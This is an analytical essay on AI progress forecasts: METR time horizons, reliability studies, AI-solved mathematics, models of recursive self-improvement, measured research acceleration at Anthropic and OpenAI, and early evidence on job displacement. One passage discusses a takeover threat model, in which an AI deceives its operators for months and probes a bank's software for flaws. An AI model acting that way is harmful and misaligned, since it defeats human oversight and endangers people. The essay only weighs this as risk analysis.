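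METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, reports that the time horizons of leading models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. Measured from 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, and from 2024 it was 89 days. Some of this acceleration came from METR's choice of tasks. The old task set gave a doubling time of 165 days from 2023. The new set gave a shorter one because it lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models.

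A few weeks later METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. At the rate since 2023 this would take 16 months, so AI would reach a working month around June 2027. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the starting point affects the answer as much as the rate does. This table gives the number of months from Opus 4.6 to a one-month time horizon:

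| Doubling time | If Opus 4.6 was at 5.3 hours | If it was at 12 hours | If it was at 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| 131 days | 21 | 16 | 6 |
| 196 days | 32 | 24 | 9 |

With a doubling time of exactly seven months, the 24 would become 27.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because there are few very long tasks and many of their human times are guesses. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Cotra, who now works at METR, still thought the result showed that progress had been faster than expected. In January, Cotra had predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, this forecast already seemed much too cautious.

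The tasks soon became too easy to measure the best models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated because leading models could already do most of the tasks. When METR added a measurement of 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update came in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a set of longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Going from 12 hours to 40 would take seven and a half months on the 131-day trend and eleven months on the 196-day trend. METR published the two results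 nine months apart, and GPT-6 Astra had been in use for some time before the second, so the faster trend fits better. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month in the spring or summer of 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours about a year after that.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power spent on reinforcement learning, or training by reward, and that share can't rise forever. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet, but it covers less than a year of that period.

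Errors in the human completion times probably don't explain the growth in time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and guessed times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the forecast by about five months if they double every 131 days. A possible remaining bias is that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

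Each doubling may not represent the same gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and compared this with the time people took. Among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Improving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models covered much of the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so the chart exaggerates their progress in that period. This effect can't explain the growth since then, which has been above 30 minutes. But nobody knows whether difficulty rises unusually slowly or unusually quickly with task length somewhere between a week and a year.

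Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. If Lewis is right, the chart can't establish that capability as such is growing exponentially. It can still help forecast which tasks AI will be able to do, provided the tasks resemble the ones METR used.

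### Clean tasks and real work

Most work doesn't closely resemble the tasks METR uses to measure AI capabilities. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, so that people and AI systems can attempt them on equal terms. Someone who has worked on a project for years already knows why the code looks as it does and whom to ask about it, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program tests it. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to accept.

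METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels. It expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A system could have a time horizon of a week for programming and a few minutes for a task a child finds easy.

AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) described how coding agents performed on its researchers' real tasks. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on a model in training, but failed at 75% of complex programming jobs on inference, the running of a finished model.

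The 46% is well below what the METR chart implies. With a time horizon of 40 hours and the illustrative β of 0.5, an agent should complete about 87% of three-hour tasks. The comparison is rough, because the OpenAI figures may cover other models, and an employee who steps in to save ten minutes may interrupt a run that would have succeeded. But these problems seem unlikely to explain a 40-point gap, much of which is probably due to the messiness of real work.

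In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and compared them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that this gap discredits forecasts based on METR's time horizon chart.

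Using an 80% success threshold makes these ratios larger. Suppose one task in six is impossible, perhaps because the employee described it badly or the data don't exist. An agent then has to complete 96% of the possible tasks to complete 80% of all the tasks. With β at 0.5, this alone would cut its 80% time horizon to a twelfth of its length, even though the agent would be just as capable. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. Knowing how often OpenAI's employees succeed at the same tasks would help, because they would fail at some of the impossible ones too.

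How much the gap matters for forecasts depends on whether it is growing. If the time horizon on real tasks were always 33 times shorter than on benchmark tasks, real work would be five doublings behind, or about 22 months at the 131-day rate. This would postpone the forecasts without overturning them. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If this continues, real work is on a slower trend, and adding a fixed delay to the METR forecast would be badly misleading. Four months is too short to tell whether it will continue.

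For its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. These two claims seem hard to reconcile, but either way the designs were poor and had improved quickly. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

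The difference may arise because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. A program can immediately check whether code runs, but it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was good. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness at open-ended tasks was no surprise. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish, so the forecasts may remain least certain for open-ended tasks, where AI is weakest.

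### How often AI gets things right

Most work requires an agent to succeed more than half the time. On the illustrative curve, an agent with a 12-hour time horizon at 50% has a time horizon of only 74 seconds at 99%. If the 99% time horizon also doubled every 131 days, it would take about three years to reach eight hours. These figures depend on the curve holding far beyond the data. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system could not score 99%. METR still expects the trend at high success rates to resemble the 50% and 80% trends, because those two are very similar.

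In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers at Princeton tried to measure reliability separately from average success. They ran agents repeatedly on two benchmarks and assessed whether each agent got the same result when it tried again, whether it still succeeded when someone reworded the request or a tool broke, whether it could tell when it was likely to be wrong, and how bad its mistakes were. Over about 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steeply, while reliability gained only five to ten points.

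The comparison supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a capable system may not be ready for important work. But it is not obvious how to compare a percentage point of accuracy with a percentage point of reliability. A rise in accuracy from 40% to 70% halves the number of failures, and so does a rise in reliability from 90% to 95%. Small gains near the top of the scale can matter a great deal to an employer. The study is good evidence that agents remained unreliable, but weaker evidence about how long they will stay unreliable.

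More recent models are much better, at least on simple questions. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when the researchers counted a question as correct only if the model got it right on repeated tries and on close variants. Of the wrong answers, 73% came from errors in seeing what was in an image, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text.

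Small error rates could produce a fall of about ten points without the models guessing. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get five tries in a row right 86% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers looked for ones that models find difficult. Still, a person would expect to get nearly all of them right every time, and misreading one in thirty simple diagrams would be dangerous in a job such as pharmacy work.

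### What the mathematical results add

AI systems that misread simple pictures have also solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reported that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

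These results are strong evidence against some kinds of scepticism. Nobody could have trained a model on the answers, because there weren't any. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI did not succeed mainly by searching for them. Experts had spent far more than a working month on many of these problems, so it is wrong to infer from METR's software tasks that AI is limited to a week's worth of thinking in mathematics.

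But in mathematics, one correct proof can make up for many failed attempts, while most work has to be done right nearly every time. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a computer can check every proof. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one proof, and the roughly 495 failures use only computing time. A system that pays invoices with 99% accuracy has only a 37% chance of paying 100 of them without a mistake. The first system could produce an important result even though it is far less reliable than the second, whose mistakes could still lead to a lawsuit.

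The proofs are consistent with the reliability studies. They show what AI can achieve when it can try many times and easily reject its failures. Much of programming allows this, and the search for new materials and for weaknesses in software probably does too, but surgery and managing a frightened workforce don't. Better tests or simulations can sometimes make it possible in those kinds of work, and how often people can build them will affect the forecasts more than another famous proof.

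### Tasks, jobs and disempowerment

The evidence best supports the claim that AI agents succeed roughly half the time on well-specified software tasks that take an expert about a week, and that the length of such tasks has been doubling every few months. Agents have gone much further in mathematics. It is reasonable to forecast that they will reach a one-month time horizon on METR's kind of task during 2027, although this assumes that the trend will continue through task lengths at which nobody has measured it well.

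METR's time-horizon chart isn't enough to support a claim about jobs. Transformer criticises people who share it as if it showed that AI would soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Besides writing code, a programmer has to find out what a customer wants, remember last year's decisions, and notice when the instructions make no sense. METR itself says that an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs. The trend makes large-scale replacement hard to dismiss, because the AI weaknesses that protect jobs are shrinking too. But it doesn't show when this would happen, since the evidence on judgement and real work is so recent that careful people could reasonably disagree by a decade.

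The displacement argument requires only a claim between these two, because an employer may choose AI that does the work worse than a person but costs less.

The takeover argument requires AI that would succeed if it tried to disempower humanity, and time horizons don't measure that. METR's tasks have no opponent who adapts after the first attempt, and nobody knows whether a month-long or a ten-year time horizon would be enough for a takeover. Parts of an attempt might allow repeated failure. A system looking for a flaw in a bank's software could fail thousands of times in private and need to succeed only once. Other parts would require reliability, because a system that had to deceive its operators for months might give itself away with one careless message. Unreliable AI is therefore less likely to carry out a long secret plan, though its operators make mistakes too. Rapid progress on tasks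 is a reason to think AI capable of takeover is more likely to exist this century, but it doesn't show how near that AI is.

Forecasts that today's AI will lead to systems that could disempower humanity within a few years usually rely on AI doing AI research. Much of that research is programming, which AI does well, but it also requires deciding which experiments are worth running. METR's staff were unimpressed by the models' attempts at similar work.

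## Whether AI will speed up its own development

If AI takes over the research that improves AI, people may get much less warning of a catastrophe. Suppose AI is five years away, at today's rate of progress, from being able to disempower humanity. Doubling that rate would leave two and a half years, and a tenfold increase would leave six months, which is little time to pass a law, let alone negotiate a treaty. The AI 2027 scenario depends on a speed-up like this, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

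The takeover and displacement arguments don't strictly require AI to speed up its own development, though they would be less urgent without it. Dung's deadline is 2100, so AI could become dangerous by then at a steady pace of progress, and employers can replace people with AI that human researchers designed.

People also mean different things by recursive self-improvement. As METR (2026) pointed out in a research note, some use the term whenever AI helps improve AI, some only when this makes growth faster than exponential, and some only when AI needs no human help. AI already helps improve AI, but it still needs people to do so. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration" instead, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

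### When part of the work stays slow

Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% as it was. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so research can never go more than five times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, then

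speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay on the company's own research, describes an example. Once AI was writing most of the code, human review became the new bottleneck.

A reader of the joint essay in Asterisk asked what would happen if AI could do 60% or 70% of AI research but people still had to supply the creative ideas. If people's share of the work took as long as it does now, research could go at most 2.5 or 3.3 times as fast. The essay says that automating parts of research would speed up the whole, but not dramatically. Even so, making three years of progress in one year would be a large change for anyone trying to regulate AI.

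The maximum speed-up also rises steeply as the human share of the work shrinks. It is fivefold when people do 20% of the work, tenfold when they do 10%, and fiftyfold when they do 2%. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on whether AI can learn the last part, which most researchers take to be "research taste", the judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing.

### When ideas get harder to find

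The bottleneck model describes how much AI speeds up research at a given moment. Whether the speed-up then feeds on itself depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ / *A*^β

*A* is the efficiency of AI algorithms. If it doubles, developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. *R* is research effort. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when research effort increases, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in METR's curve, determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

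As long as people do the research, steady growth takes more and more of them. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling efficiency, *A*, lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

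If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before. If the first took six months, the tenth would take less than one month, and all ten would take 28 months and produce a thousandfold improvement. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, and the same improvement would take 15 years. In the first case the model eventually implies infinite efficiency, which is impossible, so at least one exponent would have to change at some point.

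Growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1. When efficiency has been growing steadily, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year, so the ratio is close to the threshold of 1.

AI doesn't do all the research yet, so they also estimate how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which tripling a model's computing power adds about seven points. If better algorithms count in the same way, tripling their efficiency also adds about seven points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points have to triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition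 if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points. If AI went in that time from no help to making researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff have estimated, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback probably isn't self-sustaining yet, but that it is getting stronger.

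This conclusion is fragile. They cite another estimate, by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. That would raise λ/β to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which the 9% would already exceed. But if AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, each point added about 4%, which is below the threshold on either estimate. Two of the paper's authors described the calibration in METR's research note as "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

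Feedback that can't sustain itself may still speed up progress considerably. At 9% per point, the feedback is a little under 60% as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. If companies kept adding researchers and chips at a steady rate, feedback of that strength would eventually make algorithms improve more than twice as fast as they would without it.

### Whether computing power would hold AI researchers back

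The returns model assumes that more AI researchers mean more research. Davidson describes an important objection to this assumption, which is that AI researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as for their thinking. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers might have no more chips than before, and most of the researchers would be waiting for results.

How serious this is depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by an "elasticity of substitution". Suppose the two contribute equally to research, and AI provides 100 times as much thinking while the supply of experiments stays fixed. Research would go 30 times as fast with an elasticity of 2, and ten times as fast with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, its speed would not quite double, however many more AI researchers the company added.

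Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily computing power and research labour can substitute for each other. One of their models implied that the two were good substitutes. The other, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest AI models, implied that a company needs both. The data were too limited to show which was right.

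Experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power went into the final training of its models, and the rest mostly into experiments. AI researchers might need less computing power if they ran smaller experiments or chose them better. However, past improvements in algorithms have helped large models more than small ones, so small experiments may not show what works at full scale.

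A company whose AI earns more money can also buy more chips to improve it, which creates another feedback loop. But this loop depends on factories and power stations, and sometimes on local politics. Opposition from residents stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Davidson nevertheless expects a substantial speed-up. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he and Thomas Houlden estimate that full automation of AI research would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Respondents to a METR survey from August 2025 were more cautious. The median expert saw a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that the effective computing power behind AI would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

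### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI-assisted research. By May 2026, its AI system Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March, the company asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much.

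Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. It also thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. An influential 2025 study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that AI made experienced programmers slower. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed.

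Thomas Kwa argues that the code figures still imply that Anthropic's researchers have become more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. If coding took half of an engineer's time and every project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that AI has sped up the rest of the work too, or that engineers now write more code for each useful result. The second seems likely to explain much of the rise. When code takes almost no effort to write, people try ideas they would once have rejected after five minutes' thought. A commenter on Kwa's essay suggested that a team might test many more ideas and find good ones about as often as before.

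Anthropic's other tests measure particular parts of research. In one, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, AI agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two people closed 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

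The most relevant test of research taste used 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Claude proposed a next step based on the work up to that point, and another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. The judge preferred the best model's proposal 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. A company could use such a model to catch mistakes, but the model is still a long way from being able to run the research.

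### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the models themselves are improving, which none of these tests measures. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they compared progress since October 2025 with progress over the previous year and a half. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI assistance was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

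The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. It covers only well-specified tasks. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the central finding significant and notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

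Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had passed 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

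The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length by large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credits coding agents with that speedup, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. Epoch AI found that, on three of its four measures, capabilities began to rise two to three times as fast around the time reasoning models arrived, which supports this account of the 2024 speedup.

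METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If Anthropic was catching up, its progress should settle at about twice the old rate, whereas if AI is increasingly doing the research, progress should keep accelerating as the models improve. A year of data isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### What OpenAI reports

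OpenAI has also published data on how its researchers work. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, though they had far more computing power. Agents still did very little high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

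These figures don't measure how much faster the models are improving. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become bottlenecks. If ideas also keep getting harder to find, AI may have to contribute more each year just to keep progress steady, so it could do a large share of the work without shortening anyone's warning time.

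### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

The most striking sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If it typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four, its "perplexity" is 4 and its loss is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements of pretraining loss and argued that companies should use this measure to set shared safety standards.

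*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers the loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next piece of text therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

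AI may have caused some of this speed-up, but the data can't show how much. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the turning point as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, a problem at OpenAI made the old rate unusually slow, and fixing it made the new rate unusually fast. The data may also be flawed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the sample of code is small, and reports but doubts Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

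A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls also doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and doesn't affect that loss. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between 2023 and 2025, but its models got much better at reasoning and programming. The comparison therefore starts from a period when most of the progress didn't show up in pretraining loss.

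Other companies' data could help, because they didn't all have OpenAI's problems with pretraining at the same time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. If the losses of several companies' models began to fall faster as their research agents improved, the case that AI is speeding up its own development would be much stronger. Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

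### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad, who also criticised the theorems about power-seeking, disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs far better evidence than anyone has given. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that growth runs into physical limits. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often produced modest gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

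One of Thorstad's examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that pace eventually took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but in the returns model it doesn't count against an explosion. While research effort grew 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip grew about a millionfold, which implies that λ/β was about 5. If better chips had been able to design their successors, progress would have accelerated enormously. The dispute is about whether AI, unlike chips, can do this.

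Physical limits would eventually stop an explosion, but perhaps only after AI had far surpassed people. The point about modest gains depends on what counts as modest, so Lewis's objection about units applies here too. A small improvement in a chess rating can also take a player from usually losing to usually winning.

The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could produce a "growth spurt" that soon fades. If a program uses chips at 50% efficiency, the best possible improvement only doubles its speed. If AI improves one part of training and not another, the neglected part will eventually account for nearly all the cost. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to a robot that helps pick apples, and starts from the common observation that agents have so far taken the low-hanging fruit. Anthropic's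 52-fold speed-up is impressive, but it came on a task where Claude could time every attempt and keep the fastest.

Anthropic replies that most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI agents are already good at this kind of work, whereas ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. If that is right, AI could greatly speed up research before it had any major ideas of its own. Thorstad could accept this and still deny that AI would become vastly more intelligent than people, because an acceleration that died out after three years' worth of progress would not be an intelligence explosion. Even that acceleration could leave governments far less time than they had planned for.

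### Narayanan's four separate goals

Narayanan objects that even successful self-improvement wouldn't have the consequences people expect. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he distinguishes self-improving AI from AI that thinks like a person, AI that can do most economically valuable work, and superintelligence. He says people treat these as a single destination, as explorers far from Hawaii might use one name for all its islands. He argues that none of the four implies any of the others.

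A company's claim that its AI had built its own successor could describe very different achievements. The AI might only have proposed thousands of small changes, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked, which Narayanan calls "glorified hyperparameter search", after the routine tuning of a model's settings. At the other extreme, it might have replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expects AI to get much better soon at things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and to improve much more slowly at things nobody knows how to test, such as creativity. His new example of a limit on superintelligence is the weather, which nobody will ever forecast exactly a year ahead because tiny measurement errors grow until they swamp the forecast.

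He is right that one development doesn't logically imply another, and the distinction is useful when a company announces that it has achieved self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues think that a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for narrow skills, such as programming and mathematics, than for broad ones. But one development can still make another much more likely. AI that really had replaced the world's AI researchers could work on its own remaining weaknesses, including whatever kept it from being creative. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that discovers how models can learn from very few examples, which would quickly make its progress much broader.

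Narayanan offers his views on creativity as hypotheses, and his group is testing how well AI does open-ended research. It gives agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers have solved but not yet published. The agents can't look up the answer, and the people who judge their work have thought about the same problem for months.

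## Whether employers are replacing people with AI

Outside the AI companies, many employers use AI, but few say it has led them to cut jobs. If the first stage of the displacement argument is right, more will cut jobs because AI will cost less and cause less trouble than employees. A firm can use AI without producing more, produce more without employing fewer people, and employ fewer people while a person still makes every important decision, so each step needs its own evidence.

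### How widely firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) put the share at about 41% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23% for those with fewer than five. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services and now asks about any business function.

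Other sources give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. It uses data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, whose customers may be keener on new technology than most firms. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

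Most of this use is light. The executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls workers' adoption "widespread but shallow", because people use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers do. And 64% of the firms using AI told the Census Bureau that they had changed nothing about their business to use it. In Narayanan's four stages this is early adoption, when he would expect little effect on jobs. The displacement argument doesn't require much effect yet either, so finding little effect in the employment figures does little to show which view is right.

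### Whether firms produce more

The best evidence that AI can raise output comes from software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer completed 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The share of changes that undid earlier ones didn't rise. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't reaching the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

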